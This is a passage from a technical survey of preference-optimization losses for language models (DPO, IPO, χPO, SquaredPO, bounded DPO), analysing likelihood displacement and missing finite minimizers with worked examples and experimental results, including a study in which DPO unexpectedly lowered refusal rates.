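The reward model in two-stage training can be misspecified too. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compares two-stage training with DPO when the reward model or the policy class is limited. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy class cannot represent the optimal policy, two-stage training has the advantage, since it can learn the exact reward and then find the best available policy. If the policy class is adequate and the reward model is not, two-stage training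 can only lose information. According to the paper, the policy class is more likely to fall short at equal size, because DPO's policy must learn, token by token, a function that combines the reward with the reference model.

DPO and RLHF can have the same optimum even when the optimal RLHF policy gives a rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, which happens when the reference policy strongly favors the rejected response. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, instead state that the two methods are equivalent if and only if the optimal RLHF policy gives each preferred response the higher probability.

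Suppose the reference odds are 1 to 100 against the preferred response, the true reward gap is 1 and β is 0.5. The optimal policy's odds are exp(2)/100, or about 1 to 14, so it still favors the rejected response and violates the condition. With unlimited labels, 73 percent of annotators choose the preferred response, and the DPO loss is lowest at βh = 1, so h = 2 and the odds are the same as the optimal policy's.

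The paper's useful point is that the DPO loss can fall while the policy still favors the response that annotators rejected, because h measures improvement over the reference. Yang and colleagues add that weak gradients can trap a policy in that state. In the same single-label example, the policy begins to favor the preferred response at h = 4.6, where the slope of the loss is still about a fifth of its initial size, so training would slow but not stop.

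Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, criticize how DPO treats prompts on which the reference policy is already ideal. At the reference, h is 0 for every pair whatever the labels, and for almost any set of labels the DPO loss falls when h moves away from 0. They prove that, under mild assumptions, if a policy that minimizes such a loss improves on the reference where the reference is poor, it must do worse than the reference where the reference is ideal. Two-stage training also moves the policy away from the reference whenever the rewards of possible responses differ. If the rewards are finite, however, that change is finite and shrinks as β grows, whereas on a unanimous pair the DPO loss has no finite minimizer at any β.

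## Likelihood displacement: why preferred responses lose probability

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through h, the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The loss can therefore fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected response's log-probability falls by more.

Suppose a reference policy gives a probability of 0.4 to the preferred response, 0.4 to the rejected response, and 0.2 to a third response that annotators never saw. Training changes these probabilities to 0.04, 0.0004 and 0.9596. The preferred response is now 10 times less likely and the rejected one 1,000 times less likely, so h has risen from 0 to log 100, or 4.61.

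| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | Third | Loss at β = 0.1 | Loss at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| After training | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.9596 | 0.489 | 0.010 |
| An alternative | 0.792 | 0.008 | 0.2 | 0.489 | 0.010 |

The alternative policy keeps the third response's probability unchanged and moves probability from the rejected response to the preferred one. Its h is also log 100, so the two policies have the same loss at every β.

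Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They define it as training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the dataset. The same definition applies to a single pair. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for example because they paraphrase it, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Only a few responses to a mathematics problem are correct, so almost any displacement there is catastrophic. Razin and colleagues suggest that this explains earlier findings that DPO lowers scores on mathematics and reasoning.

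### What one update does to the preferred response

Take a single pair and one small step of gradient descent. Let a be the gradient of log π(y⁺) with respect to the model's parameters, and b the gradient of log π(y⁻). The step moves the parameters along a − b, so log π(y⁺) changes in proportion to

a · (a − b) = ‖a‖² − a · b.

The first term comes from raising the probability of the preferred response and is never negative. The second is a side effect of lowering the probability of the rejected response. If the two responses depend on the same parameters in the same way, a · b is positive, and the preferred response loses probability whenever a · b exceeds ‖a‖². Since a · b is at most ‖a‖‖b‖, this can happen only if the rejected response has the longer gradient.

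Razin and colleagues work out these terms for the last layer of a language model. The network turns the prompt into a vector v, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector w of its own, and the model gives the token a score of w · v. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If each response is a single token, the step moves v along w₊ − w₋, where w₊ belongs to the preferred token and w₋ to the rejected one. It also moves w₊ towards v and w₋ away from it. After rearrangement, their Theorem 4 says that log π(y⁺) changes in proportion to

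(w₊ − w̄) · (w₊ − w₋) + (1 − π₊ + π₋)‖v‖².

Here π₊ and π₋ are the current probabilities of the two tokens, and w̄ is the probability-weighted average of all token vectors. The second term comes from the changes to w₊ and w₋ and is never negative, so only the change in v can lower the preferred token's probability.

A model with one feature, negation, shows how this happens. Let the token "No" have the value 2, "Never" 3 and "Yes" −2, and let v start at 0, so that all three are equally likely. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves v in the direction 2 − 3 = −1, away from negation. When v reaches −1, with the token values held fixed, "No" has a probability of 1.8 percent, "Never" 0.7 percent and "Yes" 97.6 percent. "No" is now 2.7 times as likely as "Never", as intended, but both have lost probability to "Yes" because the update moved v away from the negation they share.

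Real token vectors have thousands of entries, and the same thing can happen along any of them. By Theorem 5, the log-probability of any other token z changes by w_z · (w₊ − w₋) plus a constant shared by all such tokens. When the researchers split w₊ − w₋ into a part along w₊ and a part perpendicular to it, the perpendicular part was larger for every model and pair of tokens they examined. Tokens unrelated to the preferred one, or opposite in meaning, can therefore gain the most.

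### The CHES score

In a longer response, the model computes a new hidden embedding before each token. The overlap a · b then includes a weighted sum of inner products between every embedding of the preferred response and every embedding of the rejected one. The weights lie between −2 and 2 and depend on the model's prediction errors. On average, over 69 percent of them were positive across three models and two datasets, so Razin and colleagues set them all to 1. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

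CHES = S₊ · S₋ − ‖S₊‖²,

where S₊ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over the preferred response and S₋ the sum over the rejected one. The formula has the same shape as a · b − ‖a‖², so a higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response. Scoring a dataset takes a single forward pass.

To test the CHES score, they ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by it and took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each group separately. Preferred responses always lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores, and in the lowest-scoring groups they gained log-probability. Rankings by edit distance, or by the similarity of the two final hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement.

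Part of this success may be due to length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99 percent of the inner products between embeddings of different responses are positive, so a long rejected response raises the score. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, a preferred response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 would score 100 × 150 − 100² = 5,000. Swapping the lengths would give −7,500. The difference in length was not one of the baselines, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the embeddings add beyond length. To filter data, the researchers use a normalized version of the score that replaces each sum with an average and would give 0 in both cases.

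### Single-token experiments

The paper's smallest experiments each run DPO on one prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt asks whether a statement is something the model would say. The researchers first fine-tuned each model for one epoch on answers such as "Yes" and "No", then ran 100 steps of DPO with β = 0.1. They repeated this for ten prompts and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step. In the table, an underscore marks a leading space, which makes the answer a different token.

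| Model | Trained to prefer | Largest fall of the preferred token | Largest average gains after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes to No | 0.96 to 0.27 | _Yes 0.60, Yes 0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No to Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | _No 0.44, _no 0.40 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes to No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Yes 0.71, _Yes 0.19 |
| Gemma-2B | No to Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | No 0.84, no 0.02 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes to No | 0.99 to 0.03 | _yes 0.69, yes 0.26 |
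| Llama-3-8B | Sure to Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Sure 0.86, sure 0.01 |

The drops in the preferred token's probability range from 0.21 to 0.96, but each is the largest drop between any two steps of a run, and often the probability had risen steeply beforehand. Both of Gemma's preferred tokens and Llama's "Sure" were far more likely at the end of training than at the start, so they don't meet the definition of likelihood displacement that compares probabilities before and after training. When the preferred token did lose nearly all its probability, as with Llama's "Yes", most of it went to variants of the same word.

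The catastrophic cases occurred early in training and did not last. When OLMo learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after 5 steps. After 25 steps, the probability of "_no" had risen by 0.90, and "Yes" was no longer among the three tokens with the largest increases in any run. Early stopping would have been harmful here, because at step 5 the model often answered "Yes".

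### When training on refusals reduces refusals

Catastrophic displacement persisted in a safety experiment. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. They used 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, 85 percent of them for training. Each model generated two responses per prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or non-refusal. The researchers treated refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a separate reward model to rank pairs with the same label.

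After one epoch of DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent and Gemma's from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Nothing in the training data rewarded helpfulness, so a tradeoff between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop.

The explanation is the same as for "No" and "Never". For more than 70 percent of prompts, the preferred and rejected responses were both refusals, so lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowered that of the preferred one. Training only on pairs of refusals reduced the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of non-refusals. When the researchers instead paired refusals with non-refusals written by a range of other models, the preferred responses gained probability and refusal rates did not fall.

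The size of the drop depends on the settings. The researchers chose the largest learning rate, out of five, at which the loss still fell, so a lower rate might have caused a smaller drop. They also note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign.

### Filtering the data or adding a supervised term

One remedy is to discard the pairs that cause displacement. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of training pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15 percent worked equally well, but keeping more made the rates drop again. Five percent of this dataset is about 18 pairs, which fit in one batch of 32, whereas an epoch on the full data takes about a dozen batches. Less training may explain some of the difference from the full run, but not the rise above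 the starting rate.

The other remedy keeps all the pairs and adds a supervised term, −λ log π(y⁺), to the loss. For a single pair, log π(y⁺) then changes in proportion to

s(‖a‖² − a · b) + λ‖a‖²,

where s = βσ(−βh) is the size of the slope of the DPO loss. The preferred response can't fall if λ is at least s(a · b/‖a‖² − 1). At β = 0.1, s starts at 0.05, so a λ of 0.1, the value the researchers chose for Llama, is enough as long as a · b is at most three times ‖a‖².

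The supervised term also prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. One reason may be that both responses to some prompts complied with the unsafe request, and for those prompts the supervised term makes a harmful response more likely. Filtering tends to remove such pairs, since two responses of the same type usually have a high CHES score. With cleaner data the supervised term might do as well as filtering, and it doesn't require discarding 85 percent or more of the comparisons.

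*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that a supervised term largely suppressed the decline in the probability of preferred responses under a length-normalized version of DPO. The study had no run without the term, so it doesn't show whether the decline would otherwise have occurred.

Neither remedy makes the minimizer finite. On a single pair, the combined loss keeps falling as π(y⁺) approaches 1 and π(y⁻) approaches 0. Filtering leaves pairs whose responses are easy to tell apart, which a model can more easily rank without error.

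### Displacement and divergence are separate problems

A loss with a finite minimizer can still cause displacement. IPO uses the squared loss (h − 1/(2β))², which is lowest at h = 1/(2β). In the one-feature model, with only v changing, h equals −v. At β = 0.5, the loss is therefore lowest at h = 1, or v = −1, where the probability of the preferred response, "No", has fallen from 33.3 to 1.8 percent.

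Razin and colleagues also observed displacement with IPO. In the single-token experiments, the largest falls in the preferred token's probability ranged from 0.01 to 0.87, and OLMo's "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01. The coefficient in those runs was 0.01, which puts the optimum at h = 50. The runs therefore show displacement during training toward a finite optimum, though they may not have come close to it.

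The preferred response can also gain probability. If training changes the token vectors but leaves v fixed, only the second term in the formula for log π(y⁺) remains, and it is never negative. Razin and colleagues conclude that the preferred token can't lose probability in this setting. The DPO loss on one pair still has no finite minimizer, so h grows without limit. If the probabilities start at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the preferred response's probability would approach 1.

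### Long training runs

When a loss has a finite optimum, displacement stops growing once the gap between the preferred and rejected responses reaches its target. DPO has no such target on a pair with a unanimous label, so if widening the gap lowers the preferred response's probability, that probability keeps falling as training continues.

In the one-feature model with β = 1, gradient flow makes exp(h) grow roughly like t. For large h, the probability of "No" is close to exp(−4h), so it shrinks like 1/t⁴, to about 10⁻¹² at t = 1,000 and 10⁻²⁴ at t = 1,000,000. Under IPO with β = 0.5, this probability would stay at 1.8 percent.

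*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* reports an experiment that trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts for four epochs and tracked the probability of individual responses. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63 percent lost more in each of the next three. A judge model preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 51.8 percent of the time after one epoch, 45.0 percent after two and 34.7 percent after four.

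We would expect this steady decline from a loss with no finite minimizer. The data can't show that displacement caused the drop in quality, since repeated passes also let a model memorize its labels, which could lower quality too. With the paper's own loss, only 4.21 percent of such responses kept losing probability and the win rate stayed near 51 percent, but changing the loss also changes how far the policy moves, which could explain the stable win rate.

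### Rival explanations

In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues attributed displacement to limited model capacity and interference between training examples. Neither is necessary, because Razin and colleagues observed large drops in the preferred response's probability when they trained an eight-billion-parameter model on one prompt. But adding examples can worsen displacement, even when their preferences don't contradict each other. Suppose the preferred answer to one prompt is "No", and a pair on another prompt prefers "Sure" to "Maybe". If the prompts' hidden embeddings point in similar directions, as they nearly always do, training on the second pair lowers the probability of "No" on the first prompt whenever the model assigns "Sure" a higher probability than "Maybe" on that prompt.

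A second explanation is the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes the argument. If the preferred responses follow the same distribution as the reference policy, their average log-ratio is −KL(π₀ ‖ π). This is 0 when training starts and negative after any change to the policy, so preferred responses must lose log-probability on average.

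The identity is correct, but it assumes that the preferred responses follow the reference policy's distribution, which is often false. They don't follow it when a judge picks the better of two responses from that policy. Suppose the policy produces A and B equally often and A always wins. Raising A's probability to 0.9 raises its log-ratio to 0.59, while the average log-ratio over both responses falls to −0.51. Razin and colleagues also repeated the single-token experiments on models without supervised fine-tuning, and the largest falls still ranged from 0.10 to 0.99.

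Ren and Sutherland proposed in 2024 that pushing down an unlikely response squeezes probability into whichever response is already most likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows such a pattern in Pythia-410M trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, where preferred and rejected responses both lost probability as the gap between them widened. Squeezing may well influence where the probability goes. But Ren and Sutherland analyzed a model with a fixed hidden embedding, and Razin and colleagues proved that in such a model the upward push on the preferred token always outweighs the squeeze.

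*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several papers attribute likelihood displacement to similarity between preferred and dispreferred responses, but measure that similarity differently. Pal and colleagues, for instance, pointed to pairs that differ by only a few edits. Such pairs can cause displacement in controlled settings, but edit distance did not predict it in UltraFeedback.

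The restricted penalty of Asadi and colleagues, which covers only responses in the dataset, is a possible explanation that doesn't involve embeddings. At its optimum, every response in the dataset has at most 1/e, or about 37 percent, of its reference probability, provided some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. But this would apply to all pairs alike, so it doesn't explain why the preferred responses in groups with low CHES scores gained probability.

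How developers sample the pairs also matters. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) derive that one step of gradient descent makes a response more likely if its share of wins in the data is higher than the model predicts, and less likely if its share is lower. For example, a response that won 60 percent of its comparisons loses probability if the model predicts 70 percent, which is an ordinary correction of an overestimate.

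With one label per pair, the rule implies that displacement never happens. The preferred response has won every comparison, and the model always predicts a win rate below 100 percent, so the preferred response's probability should rise. This conflicts with experiments because the formula behind the rule includes the squared norm of the response's own gradient, ‖a‖², but omits the products between the gradients of different responses, such as a · b.

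Kim and colleagues found the same limit in practice. After one training step on a single pair, the preferred response gained probability and the rejected one lost it, as their rule predicts. After one step on a whole dataset, many preferred responses lost probability, which they attribute partly to similarities in meaning between responses. Their rule is therefore best understood as describing responses that share no parameters. Sampling still affects displacement by determining how alike the two responses are. In the refusal experiment, two samples from the same model were usually both refusals, which was enough to cause displacement.

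### Vision-language models

In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3, a model that answers questions about images. They trained for one epoch on about 320,000 private preference pairs, with β = 0.1. The implicit reward of preferred responses rose until about step 1,000, then fell and ended near +2, while the reward of rejected responses ended near −25.

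Huang and colleagues call this likelihood displacement, but the implicit reward of preferred responses fell from a peak during training and still ended above its starting value of 0. Its final value of +2 at β = 0.1 means that preferred responses gained about 20 units of log-probability on average, so this is not displacement under the definition that compares log-probability before and after training.

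The researchers argue that the decline makes models hallucinate. In image data, the preferred and rejected responses often name the same objects correctly, so penalizing the rejected response also makes those correct words less likely. The model then relies on what usually appears in text. In line with this, DPO lowered the 14B model's score from 88.48 to 86.89 on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in the image. A loss that penalizes rejected responses less strongly raised the score to 89.22.

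The results for IPO fit this account less well. In the team's plots, IPO hardly changed the rewards of preferred responses, and the 14B model's POPE score rose slightly, to 88.71. But the 8B model's score fell from 88.80 to 85.57, lower than the 86.85 it reached under DPO. So something besides a declining reward for preferred responses must also affect how much these models hallucinate.

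## Preference losses that bound the gap or anchor the probabilities

Likelihood displacement and the missing minimizer are separate defects, so a new loss can fix one without fixing the other. We therefore check whether each proposed loss gives the gap on a unanimous pair a finite best value, and whether it controls the preferred response's own probability. Both checks can use the displacement example, in which the reference policy gives probability 0.4 to the preferred response, 0.4 to the rejected one and 0.2 to a third response that annotators never saw, and each response has its own parameter.

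### IPO and value as a win rate

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues propose in place of DPO, starts from a different idea of what a response is worth. Let w(y) be the probability that annotators prefer y to a response drawn at random from the distribution that produced the dataset. IPO maximizes the policy's average w(y) minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. The closed-form solution is the same as for any other reward, so the best log-ratio gap between two responses is

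h = (w(y₁) − w(y₂))/β.

A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so h can never exceed 1/β, however strongly annotators agree.

To learn this from labels, Azar and colleagues count each labelled pair twice. With the preferred response first, the target for h is 1/β, and with the order reversed, the target is 0. The average of the two squared errors is

½[(h − 1/β)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2β))² + a constant,

so a pair labelled once has its lowest loss at h = 1/(2β). If a share p of annotators prefers the first response, the best gap is (2p − 1)/(2β). At β = 0.1 this is 2.5 for 75 percent agreement, 4.9 for 99 percent and 5 for unanimity. Under DPO the corresponding gaps are 11, 46 and infinity.

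In Azar and colleagues' three-response test, DPO ended up always producing A, while IPO's optimum gives A a probability of 45 percent at β = 1 and 96 percent at β = 0.1. If a policy's log-ratio gaps are linear in its parameters, minimizing the IPO loss is a least-squares problem, which always has a finite minimizer.

The drawback is that a response's value depends on which responses it is compared with. Suppose annotators always prefer A to B. If the dataset contains only these two in equal numbers, their win rates differ by 0.5. If 90 percent of the responses are instead poor ones that always lose to both A and B, the win rates differ by only 0.05, and the optimal gap is a tenth as large. A small advantage that annotators reliably notice also counts as much as a large one.

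Fisch and colleagues criticize IPO for a related reason. If the data contain only A over B and B over C, IPO puts A ahead of C by 1/β. Adding a label that prefers A to C lowers this gap to 2/(3β), even though the new label agrees with the other two. But 2/(3β) is the correct gap under IPO's own objective when annotators compare all pairs equally often, because A's win rate is then 5/6 and C's is 1/6. The gap was larger at first because the data left out the comparison of A with C. Azar and colleagues prove that their sampled loss matches the objective only if the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. Typical preference data have two responses and one label per prompt, so a near-tie gets the same target as a strong preference.

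Azar and colleagues report a comparison of IPO and DPO that is hard to explain. Among four responses, the first beats the second 99 percent of the time but loses to each of the other two 75 percent of the time, and the fourth beats every other response 75 percent of the time. At β = 0.1, they report, IPO picked the fourth and DPO picked the first, which they attribute to the 99 percent preference. But if all pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their total wins, so DPO would also pick the fourth. Uneven sampling or unfinished training may explain the difference.

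IPO does not anchor the probabilities. Its loss depends only on the gap h, so the probabilities of both responses can fall as h approaches its target, as they did in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

### Distilling an explicit reward

Another way to get a finite target is to take it from a reward model. Fisch and colleagues first train a reward r on the comparisons, then train the policy to reproduce its gaps by minimizing the average of

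(r(y₁) − r(y₂) − βh)².

If r is finite, so is the best gap on a pair, (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β. The method needs no labels at this stage, so a developer can add any number of unlabelled pairs and score them in advance. When the pairs cover all prompts and responses, the minimizer is exactly the policy that maximizes r with a KL penalty. With only the original pairs, the third response in the example is as unconstrained as under DPO.

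Distillation inherits the scale of the reward model. If that model stops training when the gap on a unanimous pair is 6.90, the policy's target at β = 0.1 is h = 69, the same as in two-stage training. Whatever the developer assumed in choosing a penalty or stopping time for the reward carries over to the policy. IPO is a special case in which the preferred response always gets a reward of ½ and the rejected one gets 0. (Fisch and colleagues use 1 and 0, which would double IPO's target.)

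Their pessimistic version replaces the single reward with a set of plausible ones and selects the policy whose improvement over the reference, after the KL penalty, is largest under the least favourable reward in the set. They state in Theorem 2 that, among the policies optimal for some reward in the set, this is the one closest to the reference as measured by KL(π₀ ‖ π). This is true if the set contains every average of its members, but it can fail for a finite set. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference, and the set contains two rewards, one favouring the first response by 1 and the other favouring the second by 1. Any move away from the reference loses under one of the two rewards, so the pessimistic choice is the reference policy, which is optimal for neither.

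The practical loss fits the policy to whichever reward in the set it already matches best and adds a small multiple of KL(π₀ ‖ π). Fisch and colleagues relabelled pairs of Reddit summaries with a reward model that they treated as the truth, and the longer summary won 61 percent of the time. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20 and 80 percent of the time, so the sets that favoured short summaries were misleading.

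When the longer summary won half the time or less, every version of distillation beat both DPO and IPO, and a pessimistic version with five reward models generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60 percent of the time, plain distillation did best. On dialogue data without an added bias, scored by a judge model, the five-model version won 49.7 percent of its comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9 percent. Plain distillation and DPO each won 48.2 percent of theirs.

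IPO also has a finite target, so the target doesn't explain these gains. The explicit reward models probably generalized better than the policy's implicit reward. It also helped that the researchers knew length was the problem and trained each of the five models on a subset with a different length bias. An ensemble made from successive checkpoints of one reward model brought no improvement.

### Replacing the KL divergence

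DPO's logarithm comes from the KL divergence, and other divergences give other losses. Write t = π(y)/π₀(y) for the factor by which a response's probability has changed. An f-divergence is the average of f(t) under the reference policy. Penalizing it in place of KL turns the DPO loss into

−log σ(βf′(t₊) − βf′(t₋)),

where t₊ belongs to the preferred response and t₋ to the rejected one. The KL divergence has f(t) = t log t, whose derivative is log t + 1, and this gives back DPO.

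The derivation doesn't work for every f, because it sets derivatives equal across responses, which is valid only if the optimal policy gives every response positive probability. The χ² divergence, with f(t) = ½(t − 1)², can violate this condition. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, the optimal policy gives the worse one zero probability once the reward gap reaches 2β, and larger gaps produce the same policy. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* proves that, if f′ has a limit at zero, the substitution works exactly when that limit is minus infinity, whether or not f is convex.

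This condition rules out zero probabilities when the reward is finite, but when the labels are unanimous, it drives the rejected response's probability toward 0. As t₋ tends to 0 with t₊ fixed, −βf′(t₋) tends to plus infinity and the loss tends to 0. So every divergence that meets the condition produces a loss with no finite minimizer on the example pair. The choice of f can only affect how fast the rejected response's probability falls and what happens to the preferred response's probability meanwhile.

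#### χPO

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) propose χPO, which adds the χ² divergence to the KL divergence and so replaces DPO's log t with t + log t. The KL term gives the infinite slope at zero, and the χ² term limits large increases. If the true reward lies between 0 and R, the optimal policy multiplies a response's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, compared with as much as exp(R/β) under KL alone. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

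They give an example in which this matters even though nothing diverges. The reference policy produces a safe response with reward ½ half the time. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One has reward 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. The remaining probability goes to a response with reward 0. For large n, there is about a 13.5 percent chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case the learner cannot tell from the data which of them has reward 1.

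If the learner guesses wrong, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, DPO's policy produces the worthless rare response 96 percent of the time and gets an average true reward of 0.02. χPO's policy, fitted to the same wrong reward, produces that response 0.5 percent of the time and gets an average of 0.497.

Huang and colleagues also clip the implicit reward gap at 2R. The clipped loss reaches its minimum at every policy whose gap is at least 2R, so it has finite minimizers, but their scale depends on the designer's choice of R. Their guarantee assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds, that the true reward lies between 0 and R, and that the policy class contains the optimal policy and has bounded implicit rewards. Under these assumptions, the learned policy performs close to as well as any policy the reference covers well. The guarantee is weak for responses that the reference almost never produces,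 and the error bound grows with exp(2R).

In their experiment, a one-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to summarize Reddit posts. The table gives each method's win rate against a baseline, as a percentage.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

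At their best settings, χPO and DPO perform within sampling error of each other, but a poor choice of β or too many epochs does much less damage to χPO. This is partly because the same β imposes a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO.

#### SquaredPO

SquaredPO (2026) uses f(t) = ½(log t)², which isn't convex. Its derivative, (log t)/t, has slope (1 − log t)/t², so it rises until t = e and then falls. Raising the preferred response's probability therefore lowers the loss only until that probability reaches e (about 2.7) times its reference value, after which the loss rises. For a whole response, this is an increase of only 1 in log-probability, so the method assumes that the reference policy already gives good responses nearly as much probability as they should have.

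The preferred response can contribute at most β/e to the gap, and almost all the rest must come from lowering the rejected one. But SquaredPO needs a much smaller fall than DPO. At β = 0.01, the value in the paper's experiments, cutting the rejected response to 1 percent of its reference probability reduces the loss to about 0.01. To reach the same loss by lowering the rejected response alone, DPO would have to cut its probability by a factor of about 10²⁰⁰. The gap still diverges on a unanimous pair, but under gradient flow h grows only about as fast as log log t, where t is training time.

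This early flattening is probably why SquaredPO displaces less, since the loss itself does not favour policies without displacement. The two policies from the earlier comparison have equal DPO loss at every β, but at β = 0.01 the SquaredPO loss is practically zero for the one that lowers the preferred response's probability and 0.13 for the one that raises it.

The paper's theory generalizes the ceiling that Asadi and colleagues' restricted penalty puts on the probabilities of responses in the dataset. Under the same assumptions, each of these responses ends up with at most c times its reference probability, where c is the value that minimizes f. This c is 0.37 for DPO, 0.57 for χPO and 1 for SquaredPO. When c is 1, the preferred response's probability no longer has to fall below its reference value, but it still can, and it cannot rise above that value. The paper acknowledges that its condition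 is necessary but may not be sufficient.

In the four-epoch summarization experiment, the final win rates against the original model were 51.0 percent for SquaredPO, 48.3 percent for χPO and 34.7 percent for DPO. After one epoch all three were between 50.8 and 51.8 percent, so the results show resistance to overtraining more than better summaries. In a second test, with a half-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on UltraFeedback, 35.6 percent of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first DPO epoch kept losing it in the next three. The figure for SquaredPO was 1.6 percent.

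### Supervised terms and bounded DPO

When annotators unanimously prefer one response in a pair, infinitely many limiting policies achieve the same DPO loss. Adding a supervised term, −λ log π(y⁺), selects one of them. For a single pair, it is the policy that always produces the preferred response. In the earlier five-response example, where annotators preferred A to B and C to D and never saw E, the selected policy gives A and C probability 1/2 each and E probability zero. The term therefore determines the absolute probabilities, but the log-ratios of the other responses still go to minus infinity.

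The weight λ is hard to set. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that DPO's upward push on log π(y⁺) shrinks as the gap widens, while the supervised push doesn't. With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the supervised push is 20 times as strong at the start, so training is mostly imitation of the preferred responses from the beginning. This assumes that those responses are worth imitating, not merely better than the rejected ones.

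DPO-Positive (Pal et al., 2024) subtracts a penalty from the implicit reward gap whenever the preferred response's probability falls below its reference value. The penalty is finite for any positive probability, so a large enough fall in the rejected response's probability outweighs it. The loss still tends to 0 as the rejected response's probability tends to 0, with the preferred response's probability fixed at any positive value.

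Cho and colleagues propose bounded DPO, which limits how much the loss can gain from the rejected response. They replace π(y⁻) in the DPO loss with the mixture mπ(y⁻) + (1 − m)π₀(y⁻), where m is between 0 and 1. In terms of probability ratios, the loss becomes

−log σ(β log t₊ − β log(mt₋ + 1 − m)).

The second logarithm never falls below log(1 − m), even when t₋ reaches 0. At the recommended value, m = ½, reducing the rejected response's probability to 0 therefore widens the gap by only 0.69β. Any further reduction in the loss must come from the preferred response.

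If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value of log 2, the preferred response keeps at least a fraction 1 − m of its reference probability, because log t₊ must be at least log(mt₋ + 1 − m), which is at least log(1 − m). At m = ½, that fraction is half. When training lowers an average over many pairs, the loss on some of them can rise above log 2, and the bound then no longer applies to those pairs.

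Bounding the loss doesn't give it a finite minimizer. Cho and colleagues prove that for one pair the loss is lowest at π(y⁺) = 1 and π(y⁻) = 0. In the example, with β = 1 and m = ½, the loss approaches log 1.2, or about 0.18, as the parameters go to infinity. Adding a dissenting label doesn't help. If one annotator prefers the first response and another the second, the DPO loss is lowest at h = 0, where the reference policy already is, but bounded DPO's loss keeps falling as both labelled responses gain probability together, until none is left for the third. The method thus assumes that any response in the dataset, even one annotators disagree about, should have more probability than the responses outside it.

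To see where each loss leads, the researchers trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1 percent of UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses. Adding a supervised term pushed the probabilities of the preferred responses towards 1 and moved the model far from the reference. Bounded DPO made the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The model stayed close to the reference throughout, so it was evidently still far from the loss's limit.

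On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, bounded DPO scored 27.2 with the half-billion-parameter model, compared with 25.3 for DPO and 26.0 for DPO with a supervised term. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the scores were 74.3, 72.7 and 73.5 respectively. IFEval has 541 prompts, so each score has a standard error of close to two points, and each configuration was run once. Bounded DPO also scored highest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but none of these differences is convincing on its own.

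### Adding a KL penalty to the DPO loss

Since β does not work as a penalty inside the DPO loss, an obvious remedy is to add a separate divergence penalty to the loss. The direction of the divergence matters a great deal.

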